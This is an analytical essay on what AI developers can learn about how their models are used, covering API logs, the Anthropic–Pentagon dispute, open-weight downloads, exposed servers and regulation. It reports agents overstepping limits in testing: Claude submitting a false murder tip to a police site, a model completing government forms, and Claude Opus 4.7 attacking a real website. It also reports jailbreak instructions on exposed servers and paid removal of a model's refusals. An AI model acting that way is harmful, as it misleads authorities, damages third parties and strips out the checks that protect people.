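A developer that sells API access directly has its customer's name, payment details and usage records. It also has the prompts and the model's answers for as long as it keeps them.

The system instructions are often the most revealing part of a prompt. The customer's software sends them with each request to tell the model how to behave. Someone typing into a chatbot rarely explains who they are, but a software firm has to tell the model what job it is doing. For example, "You help receptionists at medical clinics offer appointments" identifies the sector and the task. Because every request from a product includes the same instructions, a developer could learn a lot from one copy for each product, without reading any patient's messages.

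But the customer decides how much to put in the instructions. Short instructions such as "Return the best slot from this list" might work nearly as well as longer ones, and they cost less.

### How the records disappear

Most developers delete API content after a set time. In 2025, OpenAI's default was to keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse, unless the law required longer. Deletion protects customers, since a developer cannot leak what it has deleted. But the developer also cannot go back to count uses it missed, or re-sort last year's messages under a new definition.

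Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer stores neither the request nor the answer. It can still run an automatic check while processing the request and keep only the result. The check covers only questions that somebody thought of beforehand, so the developer cannot use it to find an unexpected use later.

When a customer buys through a cloud host, the developer may not see any of the text under the host's terms. Resellers, which buy access and sell it on, can keep even the customer's name from the developer. If a reseller serves 1,000 small firms through one account, the developer sees a single customer with heavy and unusually varied use. Those firms may also have customers of their own, as the maker of the clinic's scheduling product does.

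Customers can struggle to find out which rules apply to them. For *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected privacy documents from 11 providers up to August 2025. The policies were vague and about 54% longer than those for older kinds of software. OpenAI had published 22 versions of its policy in a little over four years. Anthropic described its practices across a privacy policy, an addendum, 24 help articles and two sets of additional terms. A large company can negotiate its own contract, but the clinic signs only with the software firm and may never learn what data the developer keeps.

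### What a full prompt leaves out

Suppose a company sends 50,000 requests a night, each with a covering letter for a job and the instruction "Rate this text for clarity from 1 to 10. Return only the number." The developer can guess from the letters that the company works in recruitment. But the company's software decides what happens to a letter that scores 4, and that step doesn't appear in the requests. The software might reject the applicant, or it might add the score to a study of how people write about themselves. Filtering job applicants is on the AI Act's high-risk list, while the study might not affect any applicant.

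Good privacy practice makes it harder for developers to learn how their models are used. A careful company removes names and unnecessary details before sending data to a supplier, and those details often include the purpose of the request.

When an AI agent splits a task over many requests, a single request may not show what the task is for. For example, software that checks would-be tenants for a letting agency might send the model one request to find the monthly income on a payslip, another to summarise search results about a name, and another to write a polite refusal. Separately, these requests look like payroll work, research and correspondence.

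How much the developer can learn about a use depends on how the customer built the software. A single agent usually resends the whole history with each request, because the model has no memory between calls, so the last request may reveal the whole task. If the software gives each step to a separate agent, or sends some steps to another company's model, no single request shows the purpose. The developer could try to link requests by account and time, but a letting platform with hundreds of agencies would be running many checks at once, and their requests would overlap.

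### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

A legal dispute has produced an unusually detailed public account of what a developer cannot see about how its model is used. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used a version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) names two routes for classified use: Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and the AI platform of Palantir, a software company with extensive Pentagon contracts.

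The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or a main contractor and has no further role in deployment. It cannot read the department's prompts, alter the deployed model or shut it down. A safeguard in Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. Anthropic's usage policy binds the department only by contract, and the company has no technical means of enforcing it.

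Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) told an appeals court that once Claude is on classified systems, the company has "no visibility into how it is used". Anthropic had an interest in saying this, because the Pentagon had suggested that the company might have a hidden way into the model. But the government had good reason to contest the claim, and by August it had largely backed away from its suggestion.

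Anthropic knew which uses it had allowed but had no record of the actual ones. By January 2026, its policy for the department permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things.

Anthropic sometimes learned of an actual or planned use when its model or its policy blocked the customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic heard about the problem and worked with its partners to fix it. Albergotti reports that Anthropic also turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement who needed an exception to its rules for tasks including surveillance of US citizens. This evidence is badly skewed, because customers have no reason to contact Anthropic about a use that the model doesn't refuse and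 the policy doesn't forbid.

### The assurances Anthropic wanted

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person directing them. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

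Anthropic could not see the prompts, so it would have had to take the department's word that it was observing both limits. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Those calls would have told Anthropic about the uses that concerned it most. Michael described the idea as a demand for an approval role in military operations. His alarm is understandable, since a supplier that must be told about a use beforehand can also object to it. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

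After the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies on February 27, 2026, to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a legal category meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert national security systems.

### Did Anthropic learn about the Maduro raid second-hand?

Early in 2026, several news outlets reported that the US military had used Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the raid itself, though Axios could not confirm what Claude did (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Albergotti writes that Claude was on the screens of officials monitoring the operation and thinks it played no meaningful part.

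The reports differ on how Anthropic came to discuss the raid:

- A senior official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military had used its software.
- SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, has an Anthropic employee asking a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used the model.
- In Albergotti's account, the subject came up at a regular meeting between the companies. A Palantir executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon.

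Anthropic called Albergotti's account false and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. Michael later told the court that an Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor about an operation. The court order doesn't name the vendor or the operation, and the evidence before the judge did not show whether the comment was about ethics, law or Claude's reliability. Both sides agree that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

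Some conversation probably took place, because Anthropic's denial does not rule out a technical one. But the accounts from the government's side may all come from the same Palantir executive, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent accounts would be. None of them establishes when or how Anthropic first heard about the raid. If an employee had to ask a partner what Claude had done, that would fit the court's finding that Anthropic could not look it up.

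A person familiar with the talks also told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy. That confidence must have rested on the contract and on what partners told the company, not on reading prompts.

### The rulings

Anthropic challenged the "supply chain risk" label in two courts because the Pentagon had applied it under two different laws. On August 27, 2026, the judge in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company's technology was no riskier than any other AI model of the same kind.

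The federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the decision lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised.

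That fear concerns what a developer could train into a model before delivering it. It would make sense even if Anthropic never saw another prompt, so the two courts could agree about what the company can observe and still disagree about whether the company is a risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

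### A false tip that nobody noticed

Developers can miss some of what their models do even in their own activity, where no contract or cloud host limits what they can see. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes another case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step.

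The false tip went unnoticed for about two months. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic had set the task and run the model itself, so it presumably had far more information about this use than it has about any customer's, but it had no reason to look at that transcript. If a customer's agent had sent the tip through an API with a 30-day retention limit, the developer would have deleted the text about a month before anyone thought to search for it.

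Searching for something specific works better than sampling at random. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic found four incidents in which models under evaluation had reached the open internet. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, so a random sample of a million would almost certainly have missed them all.

Those transcripts had the same weakness as API prompts. The test's designers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a network setting was wrong, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website. A person reading the conversation could have taken the attack for an exercise, because the setting wasn't part of the conversation.

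### Evidence from the customers' side

Developers can also check who their customers are. In 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document from a staff member before giving them API access to some of its most advanced models. This ties each account to a real person, which makes it harder for banned users to return under another name. But the document doesn't show what the organisation will use the model for, and the check covers only the developer's direct customer. The scheduling firm's director could pass the check without the developer learning about the 400 clinics the firm serves.

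Listed companies must publish annual reports, and some of these describe the company's use of AI. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, studied 9,821 reports from 1,362 UK companies, mostly from 2020 to 2025. They searched the reports for AI terms, found 24,189 passages, and had a language model label each one by whether it described the company's own use of AI, a risk, an outside supplier or an actual harm.

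| Share of annual reports that mention | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own use of AI | 13.8% | 45.2% |
| A risk from AI | 2.8% | 41.2% |

The 45.2% figure is probably too high. Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's labels with a person's on 474 passages, and only 57% of the passages the model had labelled as a company's own use described one. The model missed very few genuine cases.

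A developer can learn little from the reports about where its own model is used. Companies name Microsoft most often as their supplier, but Microsoft also sells other developers' models, so the name alone doesn't identify whose model a company is using. Some reports mention an outside supplier without naming it. Jaworski and Sutton judged that only 4.3% of the 2025 reports discussed an AI risk substantively, with a specific mechanism and concrete controls.

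Only seven reports in the collection disclosed a harm that AI had caused. Companies write these documents for investors, and a firm whose software had wrongly rejected a few hundred job applicants would have little reason to mention it. The reports are most useful as leads. If a water company writes that it uses a named supplier's chatbot to answer complaints, a developer or regulator at least knows whom to ask about that use.

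### Why customers don't want a closer look

Customers have good reasons to limit what developers can inspect. Tao and colleagues mention that Samsung restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT after a leak of sensitive company code. System instructions can be trade secrets, since they may contain much of what a small software firm has built. Some developers also sell finished products and could copy ideas from their customers' prompts. The patients who send messages through the scheduling software never agreed to let a model developer read those messages.

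These are strong arguments against developers reading prompts, but weaker ones against their knowing what customers use the model for. The scheduling firm would give away little by ticking "health care" and "appointments" on a form when it opened its account, and its website probably advertises both. Customers would make mistakes on the form, as government agencies do in their inventories, and some would lie. But a developer could compare the answers with the volume and timing of the traffic, and could close an account over a false answer.

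Claude Gov has a safeguard that scores prompts without sending the scores to Anthropic. A hospital group could also run a classifier on its own requests, keep the results and show an auditor how many requests concerned the order in which doctors see patients. The developer would learn nothing unless the hospital group published the totals. This would protect privacy much better than handing over prompts, but somebody would have to pay for the auditor.

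Either approach depends on customers having a reason to accept it. A company that dislikes one developer's questions can switch to a competitor that asks fewer, or avoid questions altogether by downloading a model with open weights.

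## Uses of models whose weights are public

A model whose weights are public can run without contact with its developer. Free software such as Ollama loads the weights, which are files of numbers, into the memory of the user's own machine and runs the model there. Prompts and answers stay on that machine unless the user sends them somewhere. After the download, the machine doesn't need an internet connection.

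Suppose the firm behind the clinic's scheduling software switched to a downloaded model. The developer would no longer have the firm's account name, billing records or token counts. The only trace would be a request to download the model's files, probably from Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

### Copies under other names

Many people change a model before they use it. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, such as a company's past emails to customers. They may also compress it by storing each parameter less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. Anyone can upload the changed version under a new name, and other people then download it from that uploader.

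Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads on Hugging Face. A developer that checked only the download count on its own page would miss these downloads.

Some models also have more than one developer. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by further training a version of Meta's Llama, and the model had 4.6 million downloads by May 2026. If a hospital uses it, the use could belong on either company's list.

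### What a download count measures

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) track about 1,500 leading open language models. They explain that a "download" on Hugging Face is any request for a model's files, including requests from automated software. For example, vLLM, a program for running models on servers, fetches a small, old model called OPT-125M whenever it runs certain tests of its own code.

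Download counts can also greatly understate use, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. Cloud hosts keep their own copies, and some users download from other sites, such as ModelScope.

Which of these errors is larger depends on the model. Automated tests tend to use small models, which are quick to load. In February 2026, six small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 series had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the tracked models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and three other organisations combined. Small models are also cheap to run, so many of these downloads may be for real use, but downloads for tests and for working products are counted the same way.

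Longpre and colleagues try to remove the automated requests by counting one download per user per day and leaving out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. For many of their results, they also exclude downloads of models that were already a year old, because automated requests dominate the counts of older models. This seems reasonable for following trends, but it also excludes users who stay with older models, such as a cautious bank that has run the same one for two years. Longpre and colleagues accept that downloads are "at best proxies for real usage".

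Modified versions of a model reveal a little more about its uses, since someone who fine-tunes a model usually has a purpose and may mention it in the description. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM language model has 146 documented descendants. IBM could read their descriptions in a day or two and learn something about why people adapt its model.

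The family trees include only versions whose makers published them and named the parent model. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' complaints has no reason to publish the result, and good reasons not to. Some published versions are also worthless as evidence. Lambert and Brand count only versions with more than five downloads, but still attribute a jump in their count in June 2024 mostly to spam.

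### Servers left open to the internet

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but one common way of installing it opens it to the internet. It has no built-in password protection. Researchers can find these exposed servers by trying every internet address.

In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for Ollama servers every day for a year from February 2025. They contacted every public IPv4 address (the older and more common type) on the port, or numbered channel, that Ollama uses by default. They asked each server that answered which models it had installed, and sent no prompts. They found servers at 152,137 addresses in total but only about 13,000 on an average day, and about a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day.

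Other published counts range widely. According to TechInformed, a 2025 Cisco study found just over 1,100 exposed servers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports 10,600, and *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS and Censys, reports 175,108 over 293 days. The largest figures are running totals, which can count the same server again each time its address changes. A server that got a new address every week would add about 50 to a year's total.

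The scans also miss most careful users. They can't find servers behind a firewall, so a hospital with a competent IT department would probably not appear in any of these studies. Xu and colleagues also missed servers that use newer IPv6 addresses, a port other than the default or different software. Censys checks every port, and more than a quarter of the servers it found were not on the default one.

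Xu and colleagues saw SmolLM2-135M more often than any other model. It is only 271 megabytes and can run on almost any computer. Its popularity probably reflects tests and forgotten installations more than serious work. A server's owner may not have installed it, because strangers can load models onto an unprotected server.

SentinelLABS found that 48% of the servers advertised models that can call tools, meaning they can run code or operate other software. This doesn't show that anyone used them that way. At least 201 servers had standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules, which comes closer to showing what the models were meant to be used for.

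Censys sent 10,600 servers the question "What is your purpose?" and a request to repeat their instructions, and 1,500 answered at least one of the two. A model without special instructions would probably call itself a helpful assistant, whatever its owner uses it for. The owner may not know every use either, since strangers can send requests to an open server, using electricity the owner pays for.

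### A hundred trillion tokens

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what people ask open models to do. Its team came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a company that sells access to more than 300 models, open and closed, through a single account and API. They analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that had passed through OpenRouter. The team saw which model handled each request, when, and how many tokens it used, but not the text.

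OpenRouter classified the content of about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who had agreed to this in return for lower prices. A Google tool used up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt to assign it topics from a fixed list, and the team grouped those topics into broader categories.

Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Role-play, which includes games, creative dialogue and adult content, made up about 52% of open-weight tokens, and programming made up another 15% to 20%. For Chinese open models, role-play made up about 33%, and programming and technology together made up 39%.

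Role-play is plausibly common on open models, because many have weaker content filters than commercial chatbots. But the 52% is a share of tokens, and role-play software usually resends the whole story with every message. If each of 100 exchanges adds 100 tokens, the software sends 505,000 tokens in total for a 10,000-token story. One long story could therefore use more tokens than thousands of short questions. The discount probably affects the result too, since a law firm has more reason than a hobbyist to pay full price and keep its prompts private.

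A study of OpenRouter's traffic, however thorough, could not show how people use privately installed models. OpenRouter's customers pay someone else to run the model. People who run one themselves often do so because their data is confidential or because they want to avoid API fees, so they are likely to have different uses. Aubakirova and colleagues note that small models are the ones people most often host themselves, and that this use is "invisible to any centralized API provider". Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's figures but decided against it, partly because its users and choice of models are limited.

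The models people use through OpenRouter differ from those found on exposed servers. Meta's share of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, according to Lambert and Brand, who count only the ten most-used open models each month. Yet from then until the end of their year-long study, four of the ten models that Xu and colleagues saw most often on exposed servers were versions of Llama.

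If OpenRouter carried 10% of all use of open models, and role-play made up 52% of that 10%, the earlier coverage formula gives a range of about 5% to 95% for role-play's share of all open-model use. Nobody knows OpenRouter's real coverage, and it may well be lower than 10%.

### Three companies that had to explain themselves

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Over seven months, the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

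The answers contain more detail about use than any download count or scan. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the US. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. These details include the task, the purpose and the deployer, as a good inventory entry would.

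Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use Chinese models. Alibaba would have no customer account for Airbnb's use of the downloaded models.

The committees relied partly on what companies had already said publicly. Their letter to DoorDash cited an X post by one of its founders, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC story. The committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". DoorDash reported using 25 Chinese model families, but it counted only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run, so the count could omit a cheap model that did a small but sensitive job.

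The two chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, so the report is partly advocacy. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which they warn took years and billions of dollars to remove. The report's descriptions of use are more reliable than its forecasts because they come from the companies, which had little reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese technology to Congress.

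The committees also state that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the previous year. Other sources give very different figures for the Chinese share:

| Source | What it counts | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Tokens on OpenRouter for open and closed models, weekly average for the year to November 2025 | 13% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Hugging Face downloads of new models of every kind, year to August 2025 | 17% |
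| Bot Mutiny, on the House report | Downloads on the leading site, year before the report | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
| Lambert and Brand | Tokens on OpenRouter for the most-used open models, January 2026 | 73% |

Some of the spread is real growth, but much of it comes from differences in what each source counts. Longpre and colleagues include image generators and list repackagers and unaffiliated users separately, so a compressed copy of Qwen need not count as Chinese. Lambert and Brand cover only language models from known organisations in the US, China and Europe. They argue that the available measures show the same trends, and all of these sources show Chinese models gaining ground. But putting a figure on the Chinese share requires choosing a definition first.

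Writers can also present figures for one platform as global figures. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, writes that Chinese models grew from 1% to 30% of "global AI workloads" by the end of 2025. These numbers closely resemble OpenRouter's, where the weekly share of Chinese open models rose from a low of 1.2% to nearly 30% in some weeks. If they come from OpenRouter, the 30% is the share in the highest weeks on one intermediary, and it excludes nearly all use of the ChatGPT app and of models on people's own servers.

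### Rules the developer cannot check

Developers usually publish weights under a licence that sets conditions on use, and some licences include an acceptable use policy. Longpre and colleagues examined the licences of the most-downloaded models and found that models with such a policy accounted for only 9.7% of downloads in 2025. Another 31% of downloads were of models with no documented licence, so their users might not find any terms of use.

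Some developers require people to accept conditions, and sometimes to share information about themselves, before downloading a model. This gives the developer a list of names, but these models made up only about 3.6% of downloads. The list also leaves out anyone who gets a copy elsewhere.

To enforce a licence, the developer has to find out who is running the model and, if the condition concerns use, what they are doing with it. Conditions based on a company's size are easier to enforce. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Large companies are easy to identify and employ lawyers who read licences, so some would probably come forward. People who use a model for surveillance despite a ban are the least likely to report themselves.

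A model's origin can stay hidden even in a famous product, as with Cursor's Composer 2. Anysphere presented Composer 2 as its own flagship model but had built it on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the House report, as Bot Mutiny relays it, this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. The dispute is about disclosure, and there is no ruling that Anysphere broke Moonshot's licence. Moonshot may have known all along, because the committees' statement that there was no commercial agreement covers only Airbnb and DoorDash. But a developer that didn't know would have learned of the use only when it became public.

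Safeguards inside an open-weight model also do little to help its developer learn how it is used. Anthropic heard about some uses of Claude because the model refused a request and the customer complained. A user of an open-weight model can remove the refusals instead of complaining. Bot Mutiny reports that testers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

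Some uses become known because they cause damage. In the autumn of 2026 an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, DeepSeek had no logs of its use and no account to close.

### Does openness hide use or reveal it?

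One view is that a developer can no longer know how people use its model once it publishes the weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls measuring the adoption of open models "inherently hard", because users can run them on their own machines. SentinelLABS says weights end up in systems that "the releasing lab will never observe", with responsibility scattered across thousands of home networks and small servers. Its researchers could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the servers they found, so even a server that researchers can find may have no identifiable owner.

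Others argue that openness makes the subject easier to study, because outsiders don't have to wait for a developer to publish data. Longpre and colleagues released weekly download figures going back to 2020, with a public dashboard. Lambert and Brand collect their own data every day and publish the list of models they track. Xu and colleagues released their code and daily totals. Readers can therefore work out why these researchers disagree about Chinese models' share, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can check the share of ChatGPT messages about homework.

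The outside researchers are not fully independent of the companies that supply their data. Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs, which are more precise than the public figures, and four of the nine researchers on the paper work at the company. Lambert and Brand also thank Hugging Face and OpenRouter for private data. If either company stopped sharing data, the public record would get worse.

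Still, both arguments are largely right, because they are about different things. Open release lets outsiders trace which models people copy and adapt, and the public data on this is better than any closed service offers. But it provides very little evidence about how people then use the models. The committees needed seven months to get this evidence from three companies, at least one of which had already discussed its models publicly.

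## Which decisions evidence about use can support

Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, but few decisions require a complete list. An economist studying jobs needs to know which uses are common, and a good lead is enough for someone investigating a fraud ring.

### What each decision needs

Usage studies supply the shares of use and trends needed to measure AI's effects on work. Missing a rare use would hardly change these figures, and surveys can cover workers who never use AI. But neither kind of evidence measures the effects themselves. A log may contain a translator's drafts without showing whether the agency that used to hire three translators now hires one. Economists would have to link use to employment, pay and output, and they would need figures comparable between companies, which the studies don't yet provide.

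Usage shares help a developer decide which tests of ordinary quality to run before a release. Wang, Selbst and colleagues point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the tasks in standard tests often don't resemble what people do with the models. A developer could use its logs to write more realistic tests. But shares are a bad guide to testing for dangerous uses. If a developer divided 10,000 test questions in proportion to traffic, a use that makes up one conversation in a million would get a hundredth of a question. People who understand weapons have to write the tests for help with weapons, whatever the logs contain.

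Abuse investigators can work with rougher evidence, because they check each lead before acting on it. A cluster of suspicious accounts is useful even if nobody knows what share of all abuse it represents. Developers have this evidence for traffic they can read, but much less of it for customers with zero-retention agreements and almost none for open-weight models.

Whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act depends on that system's purpose, so shares of use are nearly irrelevant. The clinic and its software firm have the facts that matter, but they also have a reason to describe their system as harmless, as US agencies' use of the "high-impact" label suggests. The developer can at most raise a question, for instance if the instructions for a product sold as a diary tool mention ranking patients by urgency.

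To warn people about a fault, a developer needs to know how to contact them more than what they use the model for. Suppose a model starts to misread dates written with the day first, and a clinic's software books patients for 4 March instead of 3 April. The developer has to reach the software firm, which has to reach the clinic, but the developer doesn't need to know that a clinic is affected. If a cloud host provides the model, the host would have to warn its own customers. If people can download the model's weights, nobody could warn everyone who has done so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that models from different companies often share the same flaw, and recommends a system for sending findings to everyone who may need to act.

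### What a developer could have foreseen

Courts usually limit liability to harm that the defendant could have foreseen. Wang, Selbst and colleagues explain that the developer of a task-specific model knew its final use and often worked on it with the customer. The developer of a general-purpose model may find many uses hard or impossible to foresee. Even if it can predict the field, it may be unable to predict the particular outcome. The law doesn't hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone.

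Usage studies weaken this defence for common uses. A developer that has published the share of its conversations that are about health can hardly claim that it never expected medical questions. But it could still say that it never expected a clinic to book patients in whatever order the model proposed, without anyone reading the messages. Evidence about use can't settle how specifically the law should require developers to predict uses.

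Judging developers by what they knew about how their models are used may give them a reason not to study that use. A company that studies its logs may discover harms that it then has to answer for, so its lawyers might prefer that it not study them. Courts could reduce this incentive by asking what a developer could reasonably have found out.

Under American product law, a supplier of parts is liable only if the part itself is defective, if fitting it into the product makes it defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in the fitting. Wang, Selbst and colleagues doubt that this rule suits AI, because it assumes that a court can still tell the part from the finished product, and a company that fine-tunes a model changes the part itself. Courts would have to examine each modification and its connection to the harm, which would make cases longer and more expensive.

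### The argument for regulating uses

If risk depends so much on the setting, lawmakers might do better to regulate the settings instead of the models. Perault (2025) argues for this in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Wang, Selbst and colleagues make a more qualified academic version of the argument.

The argument assumes that harm comes from uses, which seems right for most everyday harms. One model can help with hiring, children's stories and legal drafting, which raise different concerns and already have different rules. A rule for the model itself has to ignore those differences, which is why Wang, Selbst and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) similarly proposes regulating application domains, with a high-risk tier where people must be able to intervene and a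 low-risk tier where disclaimers and information are enough.

Perault also appeals to history, writing that no single law governs how companies build computers, but someone who commits a crime with a computer is liable, just as someone who attacks a person with a hammer is. This history is selective, since American law has required seat belts in new cars since 1968, and regulators evaluate the safety of pesticides as well as punishing their misuse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses both examples to argue that industries can thrive under such rules.

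Another premise is that existing law already prohibits most of the harm, including fraud and discrimination, so governments should focus on enforcement. a16z's *A guide to crafting a liability regime* calls regulating development an indirect approach and recommends targeting the harm itself. This works when a court can punish the culprit and compensate the victim, but those remedies would be inadequate if someone engineered an epidemic with a model's help.

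Perault argues that rules on development favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers. His employer invests in the startups he wants to protect, though that doesn't make him wrong. However, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and only once or twice a year, so a high threshold would exempt nearly all others.

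### Can anyone identify the uses?

A law about uses also assumes that somebody can identify those uses. This is easy for some harms. People who lose their savings to a voice-cloning scam usually find out, and the police can investigate the crime without a developer's list of uses.

Job applicants are in a weaker position, because someone whose covering letter scored 4 out of 10 may get the same refusal as other rejected applicants and never learn that a model was involved. The employer knows, so the law has to make the employer keep records or tell the applicant. This is reasonable because deployers generally know the most about their own uses, but even an organisation with a legal duty to list its AI can miss tools its staff rely on, as the IRS did.

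Even an honest and careful deployer cannot see some harms. Suppose a model marks down job applicants who took time off to care for a relative, and 500 employers each wrongly reject two of them a year as a result. No employer would notice anything odd about two rejections, but 1,000 people a year would lose the chance of a job. Only the developer, a large software firm or a regulator could compare enough employers to find the fault.

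Governments can regulate uses even if developers can't list them, provided that deployers have a duty to know their own uses and somebody collects evidence across deployers. The laws against fraud and discrimination that Perault relies on were not designed for collecting that evidence.

### Rules that need no list

Lawmakers can avoid the problem by basing duties on something other than use. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, whoever uses it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes four kinds of threshold, only one of which requires evidence about use.

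| What the threshold measures | Example | When a developer can know the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | At any time |
| The cost of the model | Computing power or money spent on training | Roughly, before training |
| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | After training |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release |

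Timing is a large part of the case for basing duties on computing power, because a government that waits for evidence of impact can't impose duties before release. Companies can also estimate computing power themselves, without anyone having to predict what customers will do.

The objection to these thresholds is that computing power is a poor measure of harm. Wang, Selbst and colleagues write that a threshold can miss a misinformation bot that needs little computing power and catch a harmless climate model. Companies may also design their models to avoid the rule. When the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, some seed producers switched to altering crops with chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to reach advanced capabilities while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing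 parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power when the model answers. None of the threshold rules it examines places any duty on the computing power used to answer.

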